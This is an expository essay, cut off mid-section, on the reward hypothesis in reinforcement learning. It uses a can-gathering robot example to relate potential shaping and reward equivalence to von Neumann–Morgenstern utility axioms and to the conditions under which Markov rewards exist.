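# Reward equivalence, the uniqueness of utility, and axioms for the reward hypothesis

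## Basic terms of reward, return, policy and preference

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent learns how to act by trial and error. At each step it takes an action, enters a new situation and receives a number called the reward. Its goal is to collect as much reward as it can in the long run, so whoever chooses the rewards sets the goal. Expected-utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put into its modern form in the 1940s, offers an older way to specify a goal. It starts with preferences among gambles and derives from them a number for each outcome, called its utility, such that the preferred gamble always has the higher average utility.

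In both theories, an agent maximises the average of a number, so a reward is roughly a small utility. But the theories differ in which changes to the numbers leave the goal the same. This difference affects whether a reward of 10 is twice as good as a reward of 5, whether a negative reward means that something bad happened, and whether two different reward functions represent the same goal.

### The reward hypothesis

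The reward hypothesis holds that rewards can express any goal. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, put it on a web page in 2004, and the computer scientist Michael Littman lectured on it in 2017. Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a chapter of the field's standard textbook, states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. In its examples, a robot learning to walk gets reward in proportion to its forward motion, a robot in a maze gets −1 for every step before it escapes, and a chess program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise.

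Nearly every word of the hypothesis needs interpretation, and "goals" is the vaguest. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines a goal as a set of preferences about what the agent might experience, without reference to its environment. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) assumes a given environment and considers three other definitions: a set of acceptable ways to behave, an ordering of ways to behave, and an ordering of the runs that might result. Reward may be able to express every goal under one definition but not under another.

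"Expected value" means that only the average counts. A plan that yields 5 for certain and a plan that yields 0 or 10 on a coin toss therefore count as equally good, which many people would dispute. In *Markov Decision Processes*, a set of notes on an online course, Bochman (2022) reports that Littman, in a guest lecture, listed risk-averse behaviour among the things that maximising cumulative reward cannot capture.

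The "cumulative sum" could be a plain total, a total that gives later rewards less weight, or a long-run average per step, and these can rank the same two plans differently. Bowling and colleagues point out that the agent might be able to work out the "received" signal from its own observations, or that a designer who sees more than the agent might have to supply it. Sutton also hedges by writing "well thought of" rather than "equal to". Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that his statement was meant to organise people's thinking about goals, as the expected utility hypothesis had done before it. Proving or refuting the hypothesis requires a more precise statement, which in turn requires a few definitions.

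### A small environment

An *environment* consists of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states. It contains no rewards. (With rewards added, the whole package is a Markov decision process, the standard model of the field.)

One example is a robot that gathers empty cans, a simpler version of the recycling robot in Sutton and Barto's chapter. It starts in a state called Near, beside a small pile of cans. A second state, Far, has a bigger pile. The run ends when the robot enters a third state, End, which it never leaves and where it receives nothing. In Near and Far, the robot has two actions, *collect* and *move*. Collecting picks up the pile and ends the run. Moving from Near brings the robot to Far with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.2 it breaks down on the way and the run ends. Moving from Far always brings it back to Near.

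The robot earns one point per can. Collecting at Near earns 6, collecting at Far earns 10, and every other step earns 0. This is a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the state, the action and possibly the next state of the latest step. A rule that rewarded the cans at Far only if the robot had gone straight there would not be Markov, because the reward would depend on earlier steps.

A *trajectory* is a complete run, from the start state to End or on without end. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. The *discount factor*, written γ, is the number that multiplies the value of everything after a step, so that

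return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts 0.9 times as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps later counts 0.81 times as much. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the discounted sum is finite even for a run that never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step of such a run adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

If the robot moves, arrives at Far and collects, its rewards are 0 and then 10, and the return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it collects at Near straight away, the return is 6. If it moves and breaks down, the return is 0.

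A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. (A history-dependent policy may also use the past.) Three policies will be enough for most purposes:

- *Collect at once* takes the pile at Near. Its expected return, the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities, is simply 6.
- *Go far* moves at Near and collects at Far. Its expected return is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2.
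- *Shuttle* moves in both states, back and forth until the robot breaks down. It never collects anything, so its expected return is 0.

Going far is the best policy. A robot that tosses a fair coin at Near to choose between the two sensible plans has an expected return of 6.6, halfway between theirs. The *policy ordering* is the ranking of all policies by expected return from the start state.

The discount factor is as much a part of the goal as the rewards are. Going far has an expected return of 0.8 × γ × 10, or 8γ, which exceeds 6 only when γ is above 0.75. At γ = 0.7 the best policy is to collect at once, even though the rewards are unchanged. Sutton and Barto include a similar exercise, in which one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and the other gives a reward of 2 a step later, and the best choice changes at γ = 0.5.

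### Preferences and lotteries

So far the rewards have come from nowhere in particular. Expected-utility theory starts from the other end, with what somebody wants.

A *preference relation* compares things two at a time. For any x and y, x may be at least as good as y, y may be at least as good as x, or both may be true, in which case the person is indifferent. The things compared here are usually *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Every policy in the can-gathering environment produces a lottery over trajectories. Going far is a lottery with a 0.8 chance of the big pile and a 0.2 chance of a breakdown, and collecting at once is a lottery with only one possible outcome. Some of the theory applies the same idea to lotteries over partial histories, which are finite stretches of experience that may stop at any point.

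A numerical function u *represents* a preference when it ranks things in the same order, meaning that u(x) is at least u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. Suppose the robot's owner likes the big pile best, then the small pile, then a breakdown. The returns 9, 6 and 0 represent this ranking, and so do their square roots (3, about 2.45 and 0) and any other list of numbers in the same order. We can't tell from the owner's ranking of these three outcomes which list is the right one.

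The two lists rank every sure outcome the same way, but they can rank lotteries differently. If we average the returns themselves, going far scores 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 and beats the small pile's 6. If we average their square roots, going far scores 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and narrowly loses to 2.45. So at most one of the lists can describe an owner who ranks gambles by their average. An owner who would rather have the small pile for certain has a different preference and isn't being careless with the arithmetic.

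A *vNM utility*, named after von Neumann and Morgenstern, is a utility whose expected value ranks lotteries in the same order as a preference relation. They proved that one exists whenever the preferences satisfy four axioms, and that it is unique up to a *positive affine transformation*, meaning that u can be replaced only by a·u + b, with a greater than 0. Changing b moves the zero and changing a changes the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If utilities of 9, 6 and 0 represent the owner's preferences over lotteries, then so do 23, 17 and 5 (double each and add 5), but the square roots of 9, 6 and 0 do not.

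This gives a first answer to what a reward of "7" means in reinforcement learning, a question Abel and Ho (2026) ask in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. They argue that it means nothing by itself, because a reward, like a utility, is notation that gets its meaning only from the preferences it stands for. On this view, two reward functions mean the same thing when they stand for the same preferences. That seems right, but we still have to find out which reward functions stand for the same preferences.

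### Potential shaping

Suppose the robot is slow to discover the big pile, and its designer tries to help by adding a bonus reward of 6 each time it arrives at Far. The bonus raises the expected return of going far, which was already the best policy, from 7.2 to 12. But a robot that shuttles earns the bonus repeatedly, so the expected return of shuttling rises from 0 to about 13.6. The best policy is now to run back and forth until the robot breaks down, without picking up any cans. Sutton and Barto warn of the same problem in chess, where a program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even if it loses the game.

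*Potential shaping* is a safer way to add rewards. Abel and colleagues credit it to Andrew Ng and colleagues, who were looking for changes to a reward that would leave the best policy alone. The designer chooses any function Φ of states, the potential, and adds to each step's reward the amount

γΦ(next state) − Φ(state).

The agent gains reward when it enters a state of high potential and loses reward when it leaves. Let Φ be 10 at Near, 20 at Far and 0 at End. Moving from Near to Far then adds 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 to the reward, and moving back adds 0.9 × 10 − 20 = −11, so the agent can no longer gain reward by shuttling between them. The full list of rewards changes as follows.

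| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Collect at Near | 6 | −4 |
| Move from Near, arrive at Far | 0 | 8 |
| Move from Near, break down | 0 | −10 |
| Collect at Far | 10 | −10 |
| Move from Far back to Near | 0 | −11 |

The best policy is still to go to the big pile and collect it, even though the new rewards seem to describe a different task. Collecting the big pile was previously the best outcome and now earns −10. If all goes well, going far earns 8 and then −10, a return of 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. If the robot breaks down, the return is −10. The expected return is therefore 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−10) = −2.8, compared with −4 for collecting at once and −10 for shuttling. Each policy's expected return is exactly 10 points lower than before, so the order of the policies and the differences between them are unchanged.

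The 10 is the potential of the start state, and the reason is a cancellation. Write s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states along a trajectory. The added amounts, with their discounts, sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves −Φ(s₀) and a last term, which is zero when the run reaches End because Φ is zero there. In a run that never ends, the last term tends to zero as the powers of γ do, provided that Φ is bounded. Every trajectory from Near therefore loses the same 10 points, whatever the robot does and whatever happens by chance, and so does every lottery over these trajectories.

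Potential shaping preserves comparisons among inferior policies as well as the best policies, which is more than the designer strictly needed. Abel and colleagues describe the classical standard as treating two reward functions as equivalent in an environment if they have the same best policies. Far cruder changes than shaping can meet that standard. Raising the reward for the big pile from 10 to 100, for example, keeps going far as the best policy but changes how some other policies compare. Suppose a robot moves at Near and then tosses a coin at Far, collecting on heads and going back on tails. Its expected return is about 5.3 when the pile is worth 10, which is worse than collecting at once, but about 53 when the pile is worth 100, which is much better. Abel and colleagues similarly object to defining a task by its best behaviour alone. In a grid with a goal and a fire, "reach the goal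 quickly" does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start.

### The puzzle

Adding a constant to a utility function never changes the preferences it represents, but adding one to a reward function can change the best policy. Suppose we subtract 2 from every reward the robot gets before it reaches End. Collecting at once now has an expected return of 4. Going far takes two steps when it succeeds, so the 2 is subtracted twice and the expected return drops to 3.76, which changes the best policy. In a task that never ends, as Sutton and Barto's exercises show, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state and so alters no comparison. When runs can end early or late, a positive constant encourages the robot to keep going and a negative one encourages it to finish sooner.

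| Policy | Original reward | Shaped reward | Bonus of 6 for reaching Far | 2 off every reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect at once | 6 | −4 | 6 | **4** |
| Go far | **7.2** | **−2.8** | 12 | 3.76 |
| Shuttle | 0 | −10 | **13.6** | −9.8 |

*Expected returns from Near with γ = 0.9; the best policy under each reward is in bold.*

So shifting the zero changes what the robot should do, while shaping does not, even though it turned the best reward on the list into one of the worst. With shaping, three steps that used to earn 0 now earn 8, −10 and −11. No single choice of a and b could do that, so shaping is not just a change of zero and unit, at least at the level of individual steps. Preferences over lotteries fix a utility up to its zero and unit, yet rewards that differ in much more than that can lead to the same behaviour. If rewards get their meaning from preferences, as utilities do,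 it is not obvious where the extra freedom comes from.

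## How preferences over lotteries fix a utility up to zero and unit

The freedom in choosing rewards is easier to explain after the freedom in choosing utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that if a person's preferences among lotteries meet four conditions, those preferences determine a utility function up to the choice of zero and unit. The proof also gives a method for finding the utilities.

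The robot's owner now ranks four outcomes instead of three. From best to worst, the robot brings back the big pile, brings back the small pile, stays in its shed all day, or breaks down. If A and C are lotteries, then pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Only the final probability of each outcome matters, so a coin toss between two coin tosses is the same lottery as a single draw with the combined probabilities.

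### The four axioms

- *Completeness.* For any lotteries A and B, A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both. For example, the owner can compare the small pile with a coin toss between the big pile and a breakdown, even if the answer is a tie.
- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. An owner who likes the big pile better than the small one, and the small one better than a day in the shed, likes the big pile better than a day in the shed.
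- *Independence.* A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every lottery C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. An owner who prefers the big pile to the small one also prefers a coin toss between the big pile and a breakdown to a coin toss between the small pile and a breakdown.
- *Continuity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some probability p makes pA + (1 − p)C exactly as good as B. At some odds, a gamble between the big pile and a breakdown is exactly as good as the small pile.

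Completeness is a demanding axiom because it allows indifference but rules out having no preference at all. Bowling and colleagues point out that the two are different. Someone who cannot weigh justice against mercy, for example, may have no preference between them without being indifferent. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump", which Li (2025) also mentions in *From Axioms to Algorithms*. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps would hold the original lottery and have less money.

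The theorem relies most heavily on the independence axiom, which has also attracted most of the criticism. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend it with a coin that someone has tossed but not yet revealed. If the coin landed on heads, the chooser gets C regardless of the choice between A and B. If it landed on tails, the chooser gets A or B and should want the better one. The chance of getting C therefore gives the chooser no reason to switch between A and B.

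This is persuasive if the owner cares only about what finally happens, but less so if the owner also cares how widely the possible results are spread. Many risk-sensitive objectives violate independence. Continuity fails for an owner who would not accept any chance of a breakdown, however small, for a bigger pile.

### From break-even probabilities to utilities

The theorem states that preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if they have a vNM utility, and that this utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

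It is easy to check that anyone who ranks lotteries by average utility satisfies the axioms. Independence holds, for instance, because mixing in C multiplies both averages by p and adds the same amount to each. It is harder to construct the utilities from the preferences. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a method for four outcomes, which works for the robot's owner.

We give the big pile a utility of 1 and a breakdown a utility of 0. We then offer the owner a choice between the small pile for certain and a gamble between the big pile and a breakdown, and vary the odds until the owner is indifferent. Continuity guarantees that such a point exists. If the owner is indifferent when the big pile has a probability of 0.8, the small pile has a utility of 0.8. If the same procedure gives a day in the shed a utility of 0.3, the owner would risk a breakdown rather than leave the robot in the shed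 whenever the chance of the big pile is better than 30%.

Each outcome has only one break-even probability. The owner prefers the big pile to a breakdown, so by independence, raising the probability of the big pile always improves the gamble. Two gambles with different odds therefore can't both be exactly as good as the small pile.

It remains to show that averages of these numbers rank every lottery correctly. Take a coin toss between the small pile and a day in the shed. By independence, we can replace the small pile with its break-even gamble, and the day in the shed with its own, without making the coin toss any better or worse. The result is a gamble between the big pile and a breakdown, in which the probability of the big pile is

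½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.55.

This is also the expected utility of the original coin toss. Every other lottery reduces in the same way to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, with a chance of the best equal to the lottery's expected utility. The owner prefers whichever gamble has the higher chance of the best outcome, and by transitivity ranks the original lotteries in the same order.

Going far brings back the big pile with probability 0.8, which is this owner's break-even point for the small pile, so the owner is indifferent between going far and collecting at once. The two earlier lists of utilities, the returns 9, 6 and 0 and their square roots, give opposite preferences here because their break-even points, about 0.67 and 0.82, lie on either side of 0.8. So one question about a gamble is enough to distinguish owners who rank the sure outcomes identically.

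### What changes with the zero and the unit

Any two numbers could replace 1 and 0 as the utilities of the two extremes, as long as the big pile gets the larger one. Here are the owner's utilities after multiplying by 50 and adding 10, along with their squares, which we use below.

| Outcome | u | 10 + 50u | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big pile | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| Small pile | 0.8 | 50 | 0.64 |
| Day in the shed | 0.3 | 25 | 0.09 |
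| Breakdown | 0 | 10 | 0 |

On the first scale, the step from the shed to the small pile is 0.5 and the step from the small pile to the big pile is 0.2, so the first is 2.5 times as large. On the second scale, the steps are 25 and 10. The ratio is still 2.5 because adding 10 doesn't change the steps, and multiplying by 50 multiplies both steps by the same factor.

Ratios of the utilities themselves do change between scales. The small pile has about 2.7 times the utility of a day in the shed on the first scale and exactly twice on the second, so "twice as good" has no meaning here unless we choose a zero for a reason outside the theorem.

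Comparisons between sums can also change with the scale. Three days in the shed add up to 0.9 on the first scale, less than the 1 for a single big pile. On the second scale they add up to 75, more than the big pile's 60. The order reverses because the constant 10 is added three times to the shed total but only once to the big pile.

For every lottery, the expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b. The constant b enters exactly once because the probabilities of a lottery add up to 1. A return, however, is a sum over steps, so a constant added to every reward enters once per step, and its total effect depends on the length of the run. This is why subtracting 2 from every reward changed the robot's best policy.

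### Why no other freedom remains

Suppose that u and v both rank all lotteries as the owner does, by their expected values. Let u₁ and u₀ be the values of u for the best and worst outcomes, and v₁ and v₀ those of v. If the owner is indifferent among all outcomes, both functions are constant and differ only by a constant. Otherwise, take any outcome x and let p be its break-even probability. The owner is indifferent between x and the gamble, so both functions must give the two the same value:

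u(x) = p·u₁ + (1 − p)·u₀ and v(x) = p·v₁ + (1 − p)·v₀.

The p in the two equations is the same number, because it describes the owner's preferences and not either function. Solving the first equation gives p = (u(x) − u₀)/(u₁ − u₀), and putting this into the second gives

v(x) = a·u(x) + b, where a = (v₁ − v₀)/(u₁ − u₀) and b = v₀ − a·u₀.

The same a and b work for every outcome, and a is positive because both functions assign a higher value to the best outcome than to the worst. For the two scales in the table, a is 50 and b is 10.

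With infinitely many outcomes, there may be no best or worst one, but the argument still works with any two outcomes that the owner does not rank equally. If x is better than both, we find the gamble between x and the worse one that is exactly as good as the better one, and solve for the utility of x. A similar gamble works if x is worse than both.

Computers have also checked the theorem. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018) formalised it in the proof assistant Isabelle in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, and Li (2025) proved both existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, another proof assistant. Li splits independence into one condition for strict preferences and one for ties, and shows that together they are equivalent to the usual axiom.

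However, Li's version of continuity is too strong. It applies to any three lotteries, each at least as good as the next, where the first is strictly better than the last. It requires some mixture of the first and last to be strictly better than the middle one. If the middle lottery is as good as the first, no mixture can be better than it, because by independence adding any chance of the last makes the first worse. Taken literally, Li's axioms therefore hold only for a person who is indifferent among all lotteries. Applying the condition only when the middle lottery lies strictly between the other two would fix this. The problem doesn't affect the uniqueness argument above, because that argument starts from two utilities that already represent the preferences.

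### Rankings of sure outcomes

If the owner ranked only the four sure outcomes, any increasing function of u would represent the ranking as well as u does, including the squares in the table. The ranking would not even determine which differences in utility are larger. Under u, the step from the small pile to the big one is smaller than the step from a breakdown to a day in the shed (0.2 against 0.3), but under the squares it is larger (0.36 against 0.09).

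Economists call a utility *ordinal* if only its order has meaning and *cardinal* if its differences can also be compared. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe how neoclassical economists came to distrust cardinal utility and to treat choices as their main data in the first half of the twentieth century. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not fully overcome this distrust, even though they derived utility differences from choices.

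Right after stating the uniqueness theorem, Li calls utility "an ordinal concept", which is true only in a limited sense. Scoring every lottery by the square of its expected utility would give the same ranking, but a lottery's score would no longer be the average of its outcomes' scores. The coin toss between the small pile and the shed would score 0.55², or about 0.30, while the average of its outcomes' scores, 0.64 and 0.09, is about 0.37. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a utility *linear* only if it averages in this way, and uniqueness up to zero and unit holds only among linear utilities.

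### Comparing differences by comparing lotteries

A statement about differences in utility can be turned into a statement about preferences. Suppose that A exceeds B by as much as C exceeds D. Bowling and colleagues start from the equation

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D),

move the negative terms across to get u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), and halve both sides. Each side is now the expected utility of a coin toss, so the equation holds exactly when

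½A + ½D is indifferent to ½B + ½C.

If the owner strictly prefers a coin toss between A and D to one between B and C, then A's utility exceeds B's by more than C's exceeds D's. For example, let A be the big pile, B the small pile, C a day in the shed and D a breakdown. A coin toss between the big pile and a breakdown has an expected utility of 0.5, and one between the small pile and the shed has 0.55. The owner prefers the second, so the big pile's utility exceeds the small pile's by less than the shed's exceeds the breakdown's. Squaring the utilities would reverse this choice.

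The same method works for multiples. Bowling and colleagues show that the difference between A and B is α times the difference between C and D exactly when

The agent is indifferent between 1/(1 + α) · A + α/(1 + α) · D and 1/(1 + α) · B + α/(1 + α) · C.

For the ratio of 2.5 in the table, A and D are both the small pile, B is the shed and C is the big pile. The lottery on the left gives the small pile for certain. The one on the right gives the big pile with probability 5/7 and a day in the shed with probability 2/7, so its expected utility is 5/7 + 2/7 × 0.3 = 0.8. The ratio of 2.5 therefore means that the owner is indifferent between the small pile and this gamble.

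### Strength of preference or attitude to gambles

Since the theory first appeared, people have disputed whether it follows that the owner *wants* the one improvement 2.5 times as strongly as the other.

Suppose the squares in the table measure how strongly the owner feels about each outcome. The small pile is then 64% of the way from a breakdown to the big pile, but the owner is cautious and won't gamble on the big pile unless its chance is at least 80%. Now suppose instead that the small pile feels 80% of the way up and the owner has no special dislike of gambling. The two owners would make the same choices among lotteries, so we can't tell from those choices which description is right.

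Passages in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book support both readings. In one example, a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and we want to know which preference is greater. They proposed asking whether the person would rather have coffee or an even chance of tea or milk, which treats the gamble as a way to measure a difference in preference. But they also wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing for which taking averages is legitimate, and they left aside a "specific utility of gambling", meaning a liking or dislike of taking chances in itself.

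In *An Operational Approach to Uncertainty, Utility, and Subjective Probability*, Fellner considered it a serious drawback that this simplification leaves out people's reaction to uncertainty itself. Fishburn (1989), in *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern*, reexamined von Neumann and Morgenstern's passages on utility, partly because misleading statements about the theory were still appearing.

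Daniel Ellsberg addressed the confusion in a 1954 article, "Classic and Current Notions of 'Measurable Utility'". Earlier economists such as William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall had used a utility index to analyse choices without risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's index was for choices with risk, and Ellsberg argued that it was a different concept under the same name.

A utility for gambles can still measure strength of preference, and *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* later gave conditions under which it does. Suppose the owner thinks plan a improves on plan b by as much as plan a′ improves on plan b′, whether it rains or stays dry. Then the owner must judge the two improvements equal before knowing the weather. A key assumption is that the size of an improvement in the rain does not depend on what both plans would give on a dry day.

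The cautious owner breaks this rule. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and give each gamble the same strength as a sure outcome that is exactly as good, so that its strength is the square of its expected utility. Getting the big pile instead of the small one in the rain is then worth 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09 if both plans lead to a breakdown on a dry day, but 1² − 0.9² = 0.19 if both lead to the big pile. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice*, go further and give necessary and sufficient conditions for the two measures to agree up to zero and unit. All such conditions concern strengths of preference as well as choices among lotteries, so they are additional to the four axioms. Another approach is to look for strengths of preference in a different kind of choice, and Baccelli and Mongin examine the philosopher Patrick Suppes's attempt to do so.

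The dispute has practical consequences in welfare economics, where John Harsanyi used vNM utilities in the 1950s to argue that a society's good is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorems had little bearing on social ethics, since the sum of people's vNM utilities need not be the sum of their welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi by taking a ranking of riskless options and extending it to lotteries in a way that meets the conditions of one of his theorems. Dietrich's position in *Welfare vs. Utility* is closer to Sen's. He proves that some natural assumptions about welfare lead to a measure other than vNM utility.

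Ellsberg's distinction seems right, since the two owners with identical choices show that differences in utility don't necessarily reflect strength of feeling. *VNM expected utility theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point by calling vNM utility a "decision utility". A decision utility is enough to rank policies, because every policy produces a lottery over trajectories. A designer can therefore build a robot that chooses as its owner would without knowing whether the owner is cautious or has little use for more than six cans.

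## From a utility for whole histories to a reward for each step

The utility theorem assigns a number to every outcome of a lottery. If the outcomes are partial histories, the owner's preferences determine one number for "moved to Far", another for "moved to Far and collected", and so on for every finite stretch of experience. A reinforcement learning agent needs a number for each step instead, and a Markov reward must give a step the same number however the agent reached it. The four axioms do not guarantee that such a reward exists.

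### Rewards that depend on the whole past

They do guarantee a reward of a looser kind. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the increase in utility that it brings. If h is the history so far and h·t is the same history followed by the step t, the reward is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

When we add these increases along a history, the intermediate utilities cancel and leave the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one. The expected sum of rewards therefore ranks lotteries exactly as expected utility does. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) states that preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if some reward on histories expresses them. So if a reward may depend on everything that has happened, the reward hypothesis holds almost trivially for anyone who accepts the four axioms.

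However, the same step can earn different amounts depending on what came before it. Suppose the owner values the big pile at 10 if the robot went straight to it and at 0 if the robot dawdled on the way. Collecting at Far then earns 10 in one history and 0 in the other. Computing this reward requires a complete record of the past, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to keep one.

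Even an ordinary discounted return has this problem. With γ = 0.9, collecting the big pile after one move raises the utility of the history by 0.9 × 10 = 9, but collecting it after three moves raises it by 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The increase depends on the past, even though the pile's reward is always 10 and the discount factor is always 0.9. This suggests looking for two numbers per step, one to add and one to multiply by.

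### Memorylessness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh found the condition under which two numbers are enough. It concerns a history h that ends in some state, and two lotteries L and M over what might happen from that state onwards.

- *Memorylessness.* h·L is at least as good as h·M exactly when L is at least as good as M.

In other words, the past does not affect how the owner ranks possible futures. The owner who penalises dawdling breaks this rule, because after a detour that owner considers the big pile no better than nothing.

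Their theorem states that preferences satisfy the four axioms and memorylessness if and only if each step t has a reward r(t) and a positive *reward multiplier* m(t) such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)·u(h),

where h is whatever follows t and the empty history has a utility of 0.

The proof is short because the uniqueness of utility does most of the work. First, we choose the zero so that the empty history has a utility of 0, which leaves only the unit free. (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh treat the empty history as the same outcome in every state.) We then fix a step t and consider all lotteries L over what might follow it. Each lottery has two scores, its own utility u(L) and the utility u(t·L) of the same lottery with t placed in front. Both scores are averages over the possible continuations, since putting t in front does not change their probabilities. By memorylessness, both scores also rank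 the lotteries in the same order. But two such utilities for the same preferences can differ only in zero and unit, so

u(t·L) = r + m·u(L), with m greater than 0.

If nothing follows t, then u(L) = 0 and the equation reduces to r = u(t). The reward for a step is therefore the utility of taking that step and then stopping.

Changing the unit of u multiplies every reward by the same positive constant and doesn't change the multipliers. So r is unique up to positive scaling, and m is unique except at steps where every possible continuation is as good as stopping, such as steps that take the robot to End. At those steps u(L) is always 0, so m has no effect.

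The can-gathering environment has only five kinds of step, so ten numbers, a reward and a multiplier for each kind, replace an endless list of utilities for histories. If every multiplier is 0.9, the result is the usual discounted return. But multipliers can differ between steps and can exceed 1. Suppose the price of cans rises by 5% during every move and the owner cares about money. Each move then has a multiplier of 1.05, and the big pile is worth 10.5 after one move and about 11.6 after three. Exponential utility, which some risk-sensitive objectives use, also has this form.

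Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call an environment with rewards and multipliers an *Affine-Reward MDP*. As in an ordinary Markov decision process, some best policy depends only on the current state, provided every policy has a well-defined expected utility. This is because a history h changes the utility of each possible future L from u(L) to u(h) + m(h)·u(L), where m(h) is the product of the multipliers so far. Since m(h) is positive, the history doesn't change which future is best.

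Requiring m to be positive excludes one natural case. Suppose the owner moves away in the middle of a run, so that further cans make no difference, while the robot's state is still Near or Far. This indifference violates memorylessness, because the owner would have cared about those cans at the start. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) revises the axiom so that an event may either preserve the ranking of everything after it or make every continuation equally good. Events of the second kind have a multiplier of 0 and end the run as far as preferences are concerned, even if the agent keeps acting.

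### Additivity

Under memorylessness, how much a later choice matters can still depend on the history before it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom to get a sum of rewards without multipliers. Let h₁ and h₂ be histories that end in the same state, let L and M be lotteries over what follows, and let N and K be any other lotteries.

- *Additivity.* p(h₁·L) + (1 − p)N is at least as good as p(h₁·M) + (1 − p)K exactly when p(h₂·L) + (1 − p)N is at least as good as p(h₂·M) + (1 − p)K.

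If N and K are the same, independence lets us remove them, and if h₂ is also empty, the condition reduces to memorylessness. The condition is stronger when N and K differ, because the owner must then weigh the difference between L and M against an unrelated difference, and the result must not depend on the past.

An owner who discounts later rewards fails this test. For example, with the robot starting at Far, the owner might compare two bets on a fair coin. The first gives the big pile on heads and nothing on tails. The second gives nothing on heads and a 95% chance of the big pile on tails. The owner prefers the first bet, which has an expected utility of 5 against 4.75. If a successful move from Near to Far is added at the start of the heads branch in both bets, then with γ = 0.9 the first bet's expected utility falls to 4.5 while the second's stays at 4.75, so the preference reverses.

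The proof that m = 1 uses a similar bet. Let k be any history that can follow step t and is not exactly as good as the empty history, which we write as ε. A coin toss that gives k on heads and ε on tails is as good as one that gives ε on heads and k on tails. Now put t at the start of the heads branch of both. By additivity, the owner is still indifferent:

½(t·k) + ½ε is indifferent to ½t + ½k.

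Taking utilities and using the formula from memorylessness, we get

½[r(t) + m(t)·u(k)] = ½r(t) + ½u(k).

The rewards cancel, which leaves m(t)·u(k) = u(k). Since u(k) is not 0, m(t) must be 1. If there is no such k, the multiplier has no effect, so we can set it to 1.

The utility of a history is now the sum of its rewards, and the rewards are unique up to positive scaling. We still cannot add a constant to all of them, because histories differ in length.

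Additivity still allows some discounting, because it can be built into the environment. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a discount factor has the same effect as a chance of termination after each step. For γ = 0.9, every step that would otherwise continue has a 10% chance of ending the run. Going far then has an expected undiscounted return of 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2, as before. This works well when the run really might be cut short. If the owner is just impatient, the modified environment still gives the right choices, but its termination probabilities are wrong.

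Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that additivity is hard to interpret, and they offer a simpler condition that can replace it when memorylessness holds. If a coin toss decides between two histories that pass through the same state, swapping the parts that follow that state should make the toss neither better nor worse. They take this condition from Meyer's 1976 work on preferences over time.

Someone who wants at least one good day out of two would object to this version. They would not be indifferent between a coin toss that gives either two good days or two bad ones and one that decides which day is good and which is bad. Each day is equally likely to be good under both tosses, but only the second toss rules out two bad days. A sum of daily rewards cannot represent this preference unless the second day's state records how the first day went.

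### Path-obliviousness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh propose an even stronger axiom for tasks in which only the final result matters. Chess is such a task, but figure skating and diving are not, because the whole performance counts.

- *Path-obliviousness.* Suppose pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)K, where L and M start from the same state. The ranking stays the same if we replace L and M by lotteries that both start from another state, as long as each replacement has the same probabilities of final states as the original.

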